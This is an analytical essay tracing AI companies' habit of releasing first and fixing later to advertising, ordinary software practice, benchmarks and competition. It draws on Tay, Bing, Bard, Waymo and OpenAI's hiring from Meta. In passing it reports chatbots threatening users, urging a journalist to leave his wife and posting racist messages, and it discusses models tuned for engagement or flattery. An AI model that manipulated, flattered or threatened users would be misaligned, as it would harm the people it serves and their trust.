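Engineers in other industries have long worked on products that don't meet these conditions, and they look for dangers before anyone uses the product. One method of hazard analysis, STPA, comes from Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who tested separately written programs with John Knight in the 1980s. Analysts first list the losses they must prevent, such as deaths, and then the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to those losses in bad conditions. For every command a person or program can give, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, leave it out, mistime it or stop it too soon. Finally, they work out how each dangerous command could occur, even when every part works as designed.

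Google has adopted this method. In a 2024 article published by USENIX, an association of computing professionals, Google's Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss write that some losses, including privacy breaches and lost data, now need "error budgets of zero". They analyse a program that reduces a service's share of computing power when the service seems to be using too little of it. Engineers had worked hard on how the program calculated the reduction but understood less about the usage figures it relied on.

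In 2021 the program received erroneously low figures for a critical service and scheduled a cut. A safety delay gave staff several weeks to object, but they received no notice of the cut, and a significant outage followed. Faults are easier to find in hindsight, but Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that similar analyses of other systems found hundreds of dangerous scenarios before they caused an outage. Each analysis took weeks of engineers' time.

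The results of such work can go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument is made before that use begins. For example, the operator of an oil platform might claim that a gas fire in one area will not kill people in the living quarters. It would give reasons, such as automatic valves and fire walls, and support each one with calculations and test records. Unlike an error budget, which sets how many failures a service may have, a safety case requires the operator to explain why a particular disaster will not happen, and a critic can challenge any step of the explanation.

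Independent certification is meant to give critics more power by preventing the company from overruling them. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that people often presume machine learning products work until they visibly fail. It calls for a new mindset in which manufacturers show that a system is sufficiently safe before broad use. It also proposes that teams submit their plans to something like the ethics boards that review experiments on people.

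The committee was writing about machine learning in products such as cars and medical devices, which already have regulators, and did not propose certifying every chatbot. Even for those products, its advice would be hard to combine with web companies' habits, because most safety rules require new tests and certification when a manufacturer changes the system, and a click model changes with every batch of clicks. A change in where a model is used can matter as much as a change in the model. The National Academies report that models trained on images from particular MRI scanners become less accurate on images from other machines, so evidence that a model works at one hospital may not hold at another.

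### Lessons from industrial disasters

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI companies are repeating mistakes that led to earlier disasters. The title refers to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars. AUC is a common measure of how well a model ranks examples, and Google's click prediction team used a version of it in 2013. Kroll and colleagues argue that a system can score well on any such measure and still cause harm.

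Kroll and colleagues identify six lessons that organisations have failed to learn. Companies underestimate risks, reward growth over caution, are always in a rush, suppress bad news, assume that a system is safe if each of its parts is, and let operators or users take the blame. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, an internal test showed that rising interest rates could badly damage the bank. Its risk staff changed the model's assumptions in response, and about two and a half years later the bank collapsed. Kroll and colleagues see the same patterns when AI companies treat benchmark scores as proof of safety, give safety reviewers no veto, or release trial versions that other people come to depend on.

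The paper's main comparisons are all with organisations that had disasters, but many others probably rushed or ignored bad news without having one. The examples therefore show how these habits can contribute to a disaster, but not how often they do. There is also less evidence about AI companies than about Chernobyl or the Challenger space shuttle, where investigators had access to documents and witnesses.

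Kroll and colleagues regard Google's error budget as proof that software companies can restrain themselves, because managers commit in advance to delaying launches and face an awkward written review if they override the rule. But they point out that the budget controls the amount of failure, whereas safety engineering tries to rule out particular losses. They add that the budget works because outages damage the company's reputation. They expect a company to act only under outside pressure, such as regulation, when safety costs it money in both the short and the long run.

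Some AI researchers had made similar complaints earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories, and received 37 replies. Alan Winfield, who helped found the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, objected to companies releasing systems they did not understand. "All of this is just bad engineering," he said, and asked the students to imagine a railway company promising to move fast and break things. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that a civil engineer with a new kind of bridge would not just build it and let the public try it.

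Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that developers normally release something, see what happens and revise it, but that with advanced AI there may be a case in which "you only have one shot at getting something right". Phillip Isola of MIT also thought AI was moving too fast, but he gave the best defence of releasing first, which is that people find it very hard to foresee consequences. Both had signed a letter asking for caution, so we can't infer the whole field's views from theirs. Several signatories blamed decades of pressure for speed in the software industry, which is a broader explanation than advertising.

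### Objections to proof before release

The industries that critics hold up as models learned much of what they know from accidents. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. In 1938, the United States began requiring evidence that new drugs were safe before they could be sold, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Isola's point about foresight applies here too, because nobody can list every danger of a new technology in advance. But these industries turned the lessons into conditions that the next product had to meet before use. Their method also assumed that the first accident would be survivable, which Rosman questions.

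Certification can also fail. US regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and two crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing had argued that the software's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the airliner's version differed in important ways. The company was under commercial pressure, and regulators had let it do much of the safety assessment itself.

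However, the 737 MAX is a poor argument for releasing first. After the first crash, the regulator's analysts estimated that without a repair the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The regulator warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Certification had already failed because it relied on bad evidence, and the repair was not ready in time to prevent the second crash.

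Safety paperwork can also create false confidence. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a safety case. The official review found that the people who wrote the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Kroll and colleagues give a similar warning about critics a company appoints for show. A critic needs access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over the decision.

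Delaying a release can also harm people. Suppose the chatbot that seriously harms 100 people a day also saves 150 others from serious harm, perhaps by persuading them to see a doctor. Holding it back for 30 days would prevent 3,000 serious harms but allow 4,500 others, a net increase of 1,500. This objection to delay is strong when the benefits are large and the company has measured them. Companies usually haven't measured them before release, though a trial with volunteers could provide an estimate. The calculation also leaves out tail risk.

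The hardest objection is that there is no complete list of things a general-purpose model should do correctly. An engineer can certify a bridge for a given load, but a chatbot will attempt almost any request. One response is to certify particular uses. A hospital could require evidence that a tool answers questions about drug doses correctly, even if nobody could certify the general model inside it. Regular updates need not rule this out. Since 2022, US law has allowed makers of medical devices to get approval for planned changes in advance.

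For the general model, a company could make a narrower claim, such as that the model can't give a novice decisive help in producing a dangerous virus. Specialists could test this claim before release. But people keep finding better ways to use a model after release, by giving it new tools or more time to work. A safety case based on what the model can't do would therefore need an expiry date, and someone would need the power to withdraw the model when the case no longer holds.

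## Other origins of the same habits

Companies that sold no adverts also released products first and repaired them later, though the practice suits advertising well. People outside advertising also judged their work by average error. These habits could have come from ordinary software development, academic contests, the way learned models fail, or competition between companies. If any of these would have produced the habits anyway, the premise that they formed in advertising is much weaker.

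### Software sold with known faults

In May 1993 someone at Timberline, an Oregon software company, concluded in an internal memo that a bug in its program for preparing construction bids didn't look like a major problem. The bug appeared only when four conditions coincided. Two months later the building contractor Mortenson ordered eight copies of the program. That December, on the day Mortenson used it to bid for work on a Seattle hospital, the program showed the same error message 19 times. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won the contract, and then found that its price was about $1.95 million too low.

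Mortenson sued and lost. The licence, printed on the disk pouches, limited Timberline's liability to the licence fee, and the Washington Supreme Court upheld that limit in *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (Johnson, 2000). The trial judge said the ruling might have been different if the case had arisen in 1985, which suggests that such licences had only recently become normal. The first banner adverts appeared on the web in 1994, so Timberline can't have learned from online advertising to sell a program with a known fault.

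The error may have cost the customer nearly $2 million, but the maker lost at most the price of the software. Like advertising companies, software companies lost little money from their errors, regardless of how much other people lost.

In *Patching Is Failing as a Security Paradigm*, a 2018 book excerpt, Schneier contrasts two ways of making technology secure. Makers of aircraft and drugs try to get it right the first time because the consequences of failure are so serious. Software makers release quickly and send out fixes later, and the public accepts this because the consequences have usually been minor. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Assurance and Sustainability* makes a similar contrast between phones, which got monthly fixes, and cars, which makers tested thoroughly before sale because fixing them meant a physical recall.

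Both accounts treat remote repair as central, and the car industry shows its effect. In 2015 Chrysler had to fix a security flaw in 1.4 million vehicles by mailing each owner a USB drive. Tesla could update its cars overnight over the internet, and it adopted the software industry's routine though it had no advertising business.

Quick repair still depends on customers installing the correction. Schneier quotes a rule of thumb that a quarter of users install it on the day it appears, a quarter within a month, a quarter within a year, and a quarter never, so half the machines are still faulty after a month. A search engine company changes its own servers, so every user gets the correction at once. Web companies therefore had an even better reason than Timberline to repair faults after release, whether or not they sold adverts.

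*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2021), written at Google, traces machine learning's habits to programming. It describes a "hacker culture" that prizes brilliant individuals, moves fast and fixes errors as they arise. But it also finds programming's other traditions in machine learning, including a managerial one that values shared documentation and clear responsibility, so programmers could just as easily have passed on careful habits.

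Ordinary software development explains the habit of early release better than it explains tolerance for average error. Timberline's programmers treated their bug as a defect with definite causes, and nobody there would have set a target for the share of bids that were wrong. A click prediction team expects to be wrong about individual displays indefinitely and tries to reduce its average error.

### Ranking methods by average score

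That focus on the average has an older source in speech research. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter comparing people who built speech recognisers to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He complained that they spent a lot of money on elaborate systems and gained no sure knowledge. Three years earlier, a report from a committee he chaired had persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's 2010 obituary of the IBM researcher, says the letter did even more damage to speech research than the report had done to translation.

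Jelinek, who joined IBM in 1972, found a way to answer Pierce by having his group compare methods on fixed sets of training and test material, using a score that a computer could calculate. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a speech programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which research groups competed in the same way. Researchers call this kind of competition the common task method. The programme funded a set of recordings called TIMIT, in which 630 people each spoke 10 sentences, about five hours of speech in all. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) notes that TIMIT was already split into training and test portions, as modern benchmarks are.

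Wayne wanted to convince sceptics that the researchers weren't fooling themselves or their funders. Many researchers complained at first that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But the tests made it easy for newcomers to join and let funders see steady progress even when nobody had a product to sell. Most of that progress came from small improvements, and a change of 1% could be a reason to open champagne. Speech researchers valued gains of that size before Google's advertising engineers did.

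The idea of a shared test was older still. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces many of its principles to Bill Highleyman, who wrote a 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters and sent his data to other researchers by post. The word "benchmark" had a commercial origin outside advertising, in computer purchasing. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), customers ran the same program on several machines to decide which one to buy.

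Researchers now justify a new algorithm mainly by showing that it beats the best existing score on a relevant benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing a phrase, call this the field's "iron rule". The score is usually an average over the test examples, so it can hide how harmful the worst error would be.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The best methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on it, or 13 mistakes on its 10,000 test images. If a bank used such a model to read a cheque for $1,001, mistaking the first 1 for a 7 would cost $6,000 and mistaking the last 1 for a 7 would cost $6, but the accuracy score counts each as one error. The 1998 paper that introduced MNIST also described the cheque reader that passed doubtful cheques to people. A contest scored on accuracy alone gives researchers no reason to have a model pass doubtful cases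 to people.

Companies that built ranking systems borrowed this method from research. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. A team that included a statistician from AT&T won in 2009, but Netflix never deployed the complete winning system.

The benchmark tradition explains the attachment to average scores better than advertising does, because it came first and reached researchers who never worked on adverts. It can't explain experiments on users or early release, because a benchmark is a form of offline evaluation, which tests a model on stored examples before anyone uses it. Researchers trained on benchmarks therefore learned at least one way to look for faults before release.

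### The "alchemy" exchange

Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in December 2017 at the field's leading conference, then called NIPS, where he and Benjamin Recht had won an award for an influential older paper. He said alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services, but researchers were now building systems that governed health care and could influence elections. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, he wanted such systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

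Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that useful inventions have almost always preceded the theory that explains them, as telescopes preceded the theory of optics and steam engines preceded thermodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. He wrote that researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because training was not guaranteed to succeed.

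Rahimi wrote in *Response to Yann LeCun* that mathematics for its own sake would not help, and that he wanted simple experiments newcomers could learn from. He and Recht then clarified the complaint in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). They regretted that experimental work had come to mean "beating benchmarks" or trying things until something worked. They wanted controlled experiments like a physicist's, and said they were not asking anyone to innovate more slowly.

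Rahimi's remark about photo-sharing supports the idea that trial and error is tolerable where failure does little harm, but it does not explain where researchers learned the method. The bad habit he and Recht did name, the pursuit of benchmark scores, came from government-funded research. LeCun's examples imply a still older origin. If engineers in every new technology work by trial and error before they have a theory, machine learning researchers would have done so whoever funded them. Rahimi and LeCun both worked for companies that depended on advertising revenue, yet they disagreed sharply about whether the field's methods were good enough.

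LeCun's history leaves out the people endangered by failed trials. Steamboat boilers exploded so often that the US Congress passed safety laws in 1838 and 1852. Inspectors didn't need thermodynamics to test whether a boiler would hold its pressure. Engineers who lack a theory have to experiment, but they can do so without passengers on board.

### Faults that nobody can list

Engineers have another reason to repair a chatbot after release, which is that nobody can list in advance everything it should do. The number of possible conversations grows very fast with their length. If a user has only ten plausible things to type at each turn, a million billion different 15-turn conversations are possible. A company that tested a billion of them a day would need about 2,700 years to finish. On this account, companies release chatbots early because that is how they find the faults, and an aircraft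 maker that switched to building chatbots would soon do the same.

Microsoft's releases of Tay and the Bing chatbot give this explanation some support. The company earns little of its revenue from advertising (about 6% in its 2023 financial year), yet it released both products with serious faults and repaired them in public.

Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot for young Americans, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay learned partly from the messages people sent, and some users set out to corrupt it. Within a day it was posting racist messages and praise of Hitler, and Microsoft withdrew it. The company apologised and said it had tested Tay with varied groups of users but had overlooked this kind of coordinated attack. A week later staff accidentally put Tay back online during testing and withdrew it again. Microsoft already ran a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which had about 40 million users and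 no comparable disaster. XiaoIce's success was poor evidence that Tay would be safe, because American Twitter users were a different population and some of them were hostile.

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, using a model from OpenAI. Within days users were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. Kevin Roose of the New York Times published one in which its replies declared love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it had not fully expected people to use the chatbot this way. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day, and it relaxed the limits over the following weeks.

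These faults were not rare, however. Users discovered Tay's within a day and Bing's within about a week. A few hundred paid testers, told to hold long conversations and provoke the chatbot, would very probably have found both. Some faults survive any amount of testing because there are so many possible conversations, but haste better explains why companies also miss faults that modest testing would reveal. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at Bing's launch that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance.

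### Google's delayed chatbot

Competition can change a release decision without changing anyone's attitude to error. Suppose a company has an unreliable chatbot. Releasing it now would cause an expected $40 million of damage to the company, and six more months of work would reduce that to $10 million. The company should wait if the delay would cost $10 million in lost sales, but release now if a rival has already released a chatbot and the delay would cost $100 million.

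Google went through something like this with LaMDA, a chatbot it announced in May 2021. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google still let only small groups try a limited version of LaMDA. At a staff meeting that December, chief executive Sundar Pichai and head of AI Jeff Dean said the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They worried about answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. Gizmodo contrasted Google's position with that of small start-ups, which had little to lose.

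The prospect of regulation may also have contributed. Curry (2022), in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*, reported a warning from another Google executive, James Manyika, about the technology's risks, and added that regulators might step in if companies were careless.

OpenAI, which then had no adverts, released its chatbot before Google did, the opposite of what we would expect if an advertising background made companies tolerant of errors. Advertising may even have added to Google's caution. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* quotes Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, who pointed out that people who get a complete answer have less need to click around the web and return to Google. A good chatbot therefore threatened Google's search business as well as its reputation. The same article predicted that these reasons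 for caution would weaken now that ChatGPT had appeared, because Google could lose the market if it delayed for long, and ChatGPT would draw criticism that would otherwise have fallen on Google.

Google declared a "code red" and, on 6 February 2023, announced its own chatbot, Bard. A promotional example contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Mollman (2023) describes employees questioning Pichai in early March about the company's plans, after a "demoralizing" demonstration. Google still opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain later that month. In 2024, Google's AI summaries told some users to put glue on pizza. Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search* reports that Liz Reid, the company's head of search, afterwards told staff that Google wouldn't hold back AI features because of "occasional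 problems".

Google depended on advertising both before and after ChatGPT's release, and it released Bard less than four months after ChatGPT. A new competitor can explain so quick a change better than an advertising background that stayed the same. Comparing Google before and after ChatGPT is more informative than comparing Google with OpenAI, because the two companies differed in size, age and much else.

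In April 2026 Pichai said that Google had not missed the chatbot wave but had held its technology back because of concerns about safety and reliability, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). This is a flattering explanation for falling behind, but it is broadly consistent with what Google's executives said in 2022, although they then cited harm to the company's reputation as well as wrong answers.

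### Waymo and Tesla

Waymo began in 2009 as a project inside Google, funded by the same advertising money, but it worked much more cautiously. In 2013 Google let employees commute in cars that drove themselves on freeways while the person at the wheel supervised. Cameras showed people using their phones, and one asleep. Google could have released the system and improved the warnings later, but it dropped that product and worked on cars that would need no supervision. Waymo, by then a separate company under Alphabet, opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, eleven years after the project began.

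Its record since then is good on average. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). There is less evidence about deaths, because Americans have only a little over one road death per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in about three deaths, too few for a precise comparison.

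On 11 November 2026 California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no crashes or injuries, and paused its freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. As of 18 November it was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Despite the good average, the state acted on dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused an injury and that an advertising company's logs would not have recorded as a problem.

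The stakes alone don't explain Waymo's caution, because Tesla faced similar stakes and acted differently. In October 2020 Tesla began giving selected customers a test version of software that could steer through city streets, and by late 2022 any North American buyer who had paid for it could use it. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because of the software's behaviour at junctions and other faults, which it fixed with an update over the internet. Tesla required a human driver to supervise the software and told that driver to take responsibility. Waymo had no driver to hold responsible, and it needed the state's permission to carry passengers.

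| Product | Company's dependence on advertising | What restrained the company | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, before ChatGPT | Heavy | Risk to its name and its search business | Held back |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | None at the time | Little to lose | Released |
| Tay, 2016 | Slight | Risk to its name | Released, withdrew within a day |
| Bing chatbot, 2023 | Slight | Risk to its name, but a small share of search to lose | Released, then restricted |
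| Waymo | Heavy, through its parent | Liability for crashes, state permits | Tested for years |
| Tesla's driving software | None | A human driver to take the blame | Released to customers, then corrected |

These six cases are famous rather than representative, and the two from Microsoft involved its search staff, who worked alongside an advertising business. Even so, the two products that were held back were the ones whose makers depended most on adverts. What a company stood to lose, who would pay for an accident and whether it needed permission predict caution better than an advertising background does. Tay fits this pattern least well, since Microsoft had a reputation to protect and little to gain, but seems to have misjudged the risk.

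### What advertising may have added

The cases mostly provide evidence about release timing, which senior executives decide. They provide less evidence about what engineers measure every day, where advertising is more likely to have had an influence of its own.

One thing advertising added was scale. Timberline sold eight copies to Mortenson, and TIMIT had 630 speakers. Advertising let web companies offer their services for free, so their engineers got used to releasing changes to hundreds of millions of people who had not negotiated a contract. A fault that is tolerable in eight copies can be serious when it reaches that many people.

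Constant measurement is another origin of these habits. Click logs grow every second, unlike benchmarks, which may stay the same for years, and they make some kinds of work look more valuable than others. Hutchinson and colleagues observe that companies measure a product's value in clicks and views but find it much harder to value improvements to the shared systems behind it. Careful work on data or on preventing faults produces no clicks, so engineers can easily end up spending their time on other things.

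Advertising's most distinctive addition is engagement as a goal, which means trying to increase how often and how long people use a product. A company that sells adverts earns more from each extra page a person views. None of the rival explanations accounts for this goal well. Timberline earned the same fee whether Mortenson used its program for an hour or a year, and speech researchers judged their systems by how many words they got wrong. Competition encourages companies to win customers, but not necessarily to increase the time those customers spend on the product.

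A chatbot company funded by subscriptions has less reason to want heavy use. Customers must find the product useful enough to renew, but an extra hour of conversation adds computing costs and no revenue. Investors may still reward heavy use, and the company may plan to sell adverts later. If neither reason applied and its staff still judged their models by time spent or daily visits, that would be better evidence of a habit carried over from advertising than any early release.

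## How people, tools and measures reached the frontier laboratories

OpenAI sold no adverts until 2026, but by late 2025 about a fifth of its staff had worked at Meta. The Information, a technology news site, found about 630 former Meta employees among people who listed OpenAI as their employer on LinkedIn, when the company had roughly 3,000 staff. They had their own channel on OpenAI's internal Slack. This makes OpenAI the obvious place to check whether ranking companies passed their habits to frontier laboratories they didn't own.

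### Former Meta staff at OpenAI

The count doesn't show how many of these people had worked on adverts, since Meta also employs people to run data centres, design headsets and maintain WhatsApp. If one in five of the 630 came from advertising teams, they made up about 4% of OpenAI's staff, and if half did, about 10%. The whole group's share may also have changed. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees by July 2026, according to The Information, and the same 630 people would be 14% of its staff.

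It is also unclear whether Meta was an unusually large source, because there are no similar figures for Anthropic and the other laboratories to show whether 20% is high. There is no matching count of former Google staff either, only scattered reports. Alphabet employs more than twice as many people as Meta, so a laboratory that recruited at the same rate from both would have more than twice as many former Google staff. In early 2023 The Information reported that OpenAI had hired at least five Google AI employees who helped prepare ChatGPT for its launch, and at least four more from Google Brain soon afterwards, but these were AI researchers rather than advertising engineers.

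Shortly after leaving OpenAI, Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build its coding tool Codex, wrote in a July 2025 blog post that many of the company's engineers came from Meta. He said it resembled early Facebook, with a hugely popular consumer app, immature infrastructure and a desire to move very quickly. But he had no inside knowledge of early Facebook, and all three similarities would fit almost any start-up with a sudden hit. He also compared OpenAI's beginnings to Los Alamos, where scientists developed the atomic bomb.

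Some OpenAI employees thought Meta's influence was real and disliked it. An internal task force asked staff whether the company was becoming "too much like Meta", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*, which summarises The Information's reporting. The article also says that Mira Murati, chief technology officer until 2024, left partly because she opposed the company's focus on user growth. The survey shows that people inside OpenAI noticed a change and associated it with Meta, though they might have blamed Meta for changes that fast growth alone would have brought.

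### Simo, Raji and Quiñonero Candela

Fidji Simo was the most senior of the former Meta staff. At Facebook she worked on adverts in the phone app's news feed and later ran the whole app. She then led Instacart, a grocery delivery company with a large advertising business, and joined OpenAI in the summer of 2025 to run its products and business. At her first all-staff meeting, she said she didn't want to repeat her time at Meta. She went on medical leave in April 2026 and gave up the full-time job in July, staying on as a part-time adviser (Stanciuc, 2026, *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job*).

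Vijaye Raji led engineering for consumer products at Meta for a decade. In September 2025 he became OpenAI's chief technology officer for applications, responsible for engineering on ChatGPT and Codex. In a reorganisation in May 2026 he took charge of core infrastructure, adverts, data science and growth, according to AIChief's *OpenAI reshuffles leaders to conquer AI agent race*.

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's career is the clearest example of a path from click prediction to a frontier laboratory. He co-wrote both the Bing paper on estimating the effects of changes to an advert system and the Facebook paper that combined decision trees with logistic regression. According to *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021), he was running a team that predicted clicks at Bing when he visited Facebook in 2012 and watched a single engineer make a major change to the website.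 At Microsoft that would have required a lot of paperwork. He accepted a job at Facebook within a week.

At Facebook, his advertising team used to take six to eight weeks to build and test a new model, and he helped cut that to one week. The news feed team then adopted the same techniques to predict who would like or share a post instead of who would click an advert. He later led a group that built a shared system for training models, and by mid-2016 more than a quarter of Facebook's engineers were using it.

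Krishna Gade, an engineering manager for the news feed from 2016 to 2018, told Hao that teams tested each new model from that system on a small share of users and discarded it if engagement fell too far. They did this even with models meant to catch posts that broke Facebook's rules. Engagement was a guardrail metric, so teams could reject a model because it removed harmful posts that people enjoyed.

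Quiñonero Candela's job at OpenAI was quite different. He headed Preparedness, the team that assesses whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and chaired the group that reviewed models before release, according to his CV on the profile site Stackforce (*Joaquin Quiñonero Candela*). The CV dates this job from March 2024, but Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* says he took over the team that July. He left the post in April 2025 for an internship on OpenAI's health team, ran recruiting from June 2025 to February 2026, and has since been a member of the technical staff.

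His career shows that an engineer can change jobs without bringing old habits along. He had spent years releasing models quickly and watching the click logs, and he went on to review dangers before release. Since 2018 he had also led Facebook's work on the harm its algorithms might do, so he may have learned caution there. He later moved to recruiting, but that cannot account for most of the 630 former Meta staff, because he had been in the job only a few weeks when French-Owen described the flow of engineers as already under way.

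Other senior people from social media have left. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's former product chief, who had directed products at Instagram and Twitter, announced his departure in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) linked a wave of departures that summer to a planned stock market listing and an effort to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. But OpenAI has still hired people with Meta experience. Its *Arvind KC appointed Chief People Officer* (2026) introduced a new head of personnel who had held senior jobs at Meta and Google.

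### Statsig and the count of daily users

Software is easier to trace than culture. Raji joined OpenAI because it was buying his company, Statsig, which sells tools for running A/B tests and turning features on and off. He founded it in 2021, and the price was $1.1 billion in OpenAI shares, according to Free Press Journal's *Indian-Origin Vijaye Raji Becomes OpenAI’s New CTO of Applications*. Statsig offered other companies tools like Gatekeeper, which Facebook's engineers had built for their own use.

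OpenAI used Statsig's testing tools before it bought the company. OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) says the tools had "already played a central role in how we ship and learn quickly". This path would count as evidence of influence, because it connects a named engineer, Raji, with a product modelled on what he had used at Facebook. But the product was also on general sale. Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool, Claude Code, listed Statsig as the service that received data on delays, reliability and usage. Buying a testing tool doesn't commit a company to any particular measure of success. A hospital, for example, can use a web company's software to randomise appointment letters.

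Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, introduced usage tracking in early 2023, and some of his colleagues found it controversial. OpenAI had until recently been mainly a research organisation, and its staff were used to judging models by benchmarks. Turley had managed products at Dropbox, which sells file storage, and at Instacart, rather than at Meta or Google. By then consumer software companies of every kind counted their daily users, so OpenAI could have started doing so without hiring anyone from a social network.

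Counting users is harmless in itself, but a target for daily users rewards some changes more than others:

average daily users = weekly users × average days of use per week / 7

If 700 million people each use a chatbot on two days a week, the company averages 200 million users a day. It can raise that average by 5% without any new users if existing users come back on an average of 2.1 days instead. They might do so because the chatbot has become more useful, or because it has become more flattering or harder to stop using, and the count doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Facebook had a similar measure, L6/7, which was the share of people who logged in on at least six of the previous seven days.

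According to the New York Times, Turley told staff in October 2025 that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI was therefore pursuing frequent use before it showed adverts. But Turley's stated reason was competition, which would push a company towards such a goal whatever work its staff had done before.

A more troubling report, relayed by The Decoder, concerns post-training, the stage at which researchers adjust how a model answers people. It describes signs that engagement measures had begun to take precedence there, although OpenAI's research was supposed to be separate from its commercial side. The Decoder connects this to ChatGPT's tendency to end answers with several suggested questions, and to a goal of getting people to log in daily rather than weekly or monthly. Suggested questions can also be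 useful, and the report relies on unnamed employees. If it is right, engagement measures affected the model itself as well as the app, much as predicted clicks determine which adverts a person sees.

### Content moderation

Social networks also passed on methods for limiting harm. A large network writes detailed rules about forbidden content, pays people to label examples, and trains a classifier to sort new posts into categories. Moderators then check samples to estimate prevalence, the share of views or users affected by a given problem. In late 2020 Facebook estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views of content on the site included hate speech.

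OpenAI drew people and methods from content moderation. Dave Willner, who led its trust and safety team from early 2022 until July 2023, had helped write Facebook's first content rules. In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, a contractor that also supplied moderators to Facebook, to label passages describing violence, hatred and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labels to train a classifier to detect such text. Billy Perrigo of TIME reported in January 2023 that Sama's workers in Kenya took home less than $2 an hour, and that some found the material traumatic.

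Even the name of the work probably came from Facebook. When Raji joined, OpenAI said he would be responsible for "Integrity", which is what Facebook calls its work against abuse and harmful content. Many other companies call it trust and safety, so OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen the same name as Facebook independently.

The people who brought these methods also brought useful experience. Someone who has moderated a social network knows that users will attack any new product, as Microsoft learned from Tay. But checking samples works better for common harms than for rare ones, which even a large sample can miss. French-Owen wrote that more people at OpenAI worked on safety than outsiders might guess, and that he mostly saw work on practical dangers. His list included hate speech and self-harm, which any moderator would recognize, but also help with making biological weapons, a danger that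 can't be judged by how often it occurs.

### Adverts in ChatGPT

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was publicly wary of adverts for years. In 2024 he said he liked having paying customers because it meant they were not the product. In June 2025, according to The Decoder, he said letting payments alter ChatGPT's answers would be a "trust-destroying moment". OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts, and on 9 February it began showing them in the United States to adults using the free version or the cheapest subscription.

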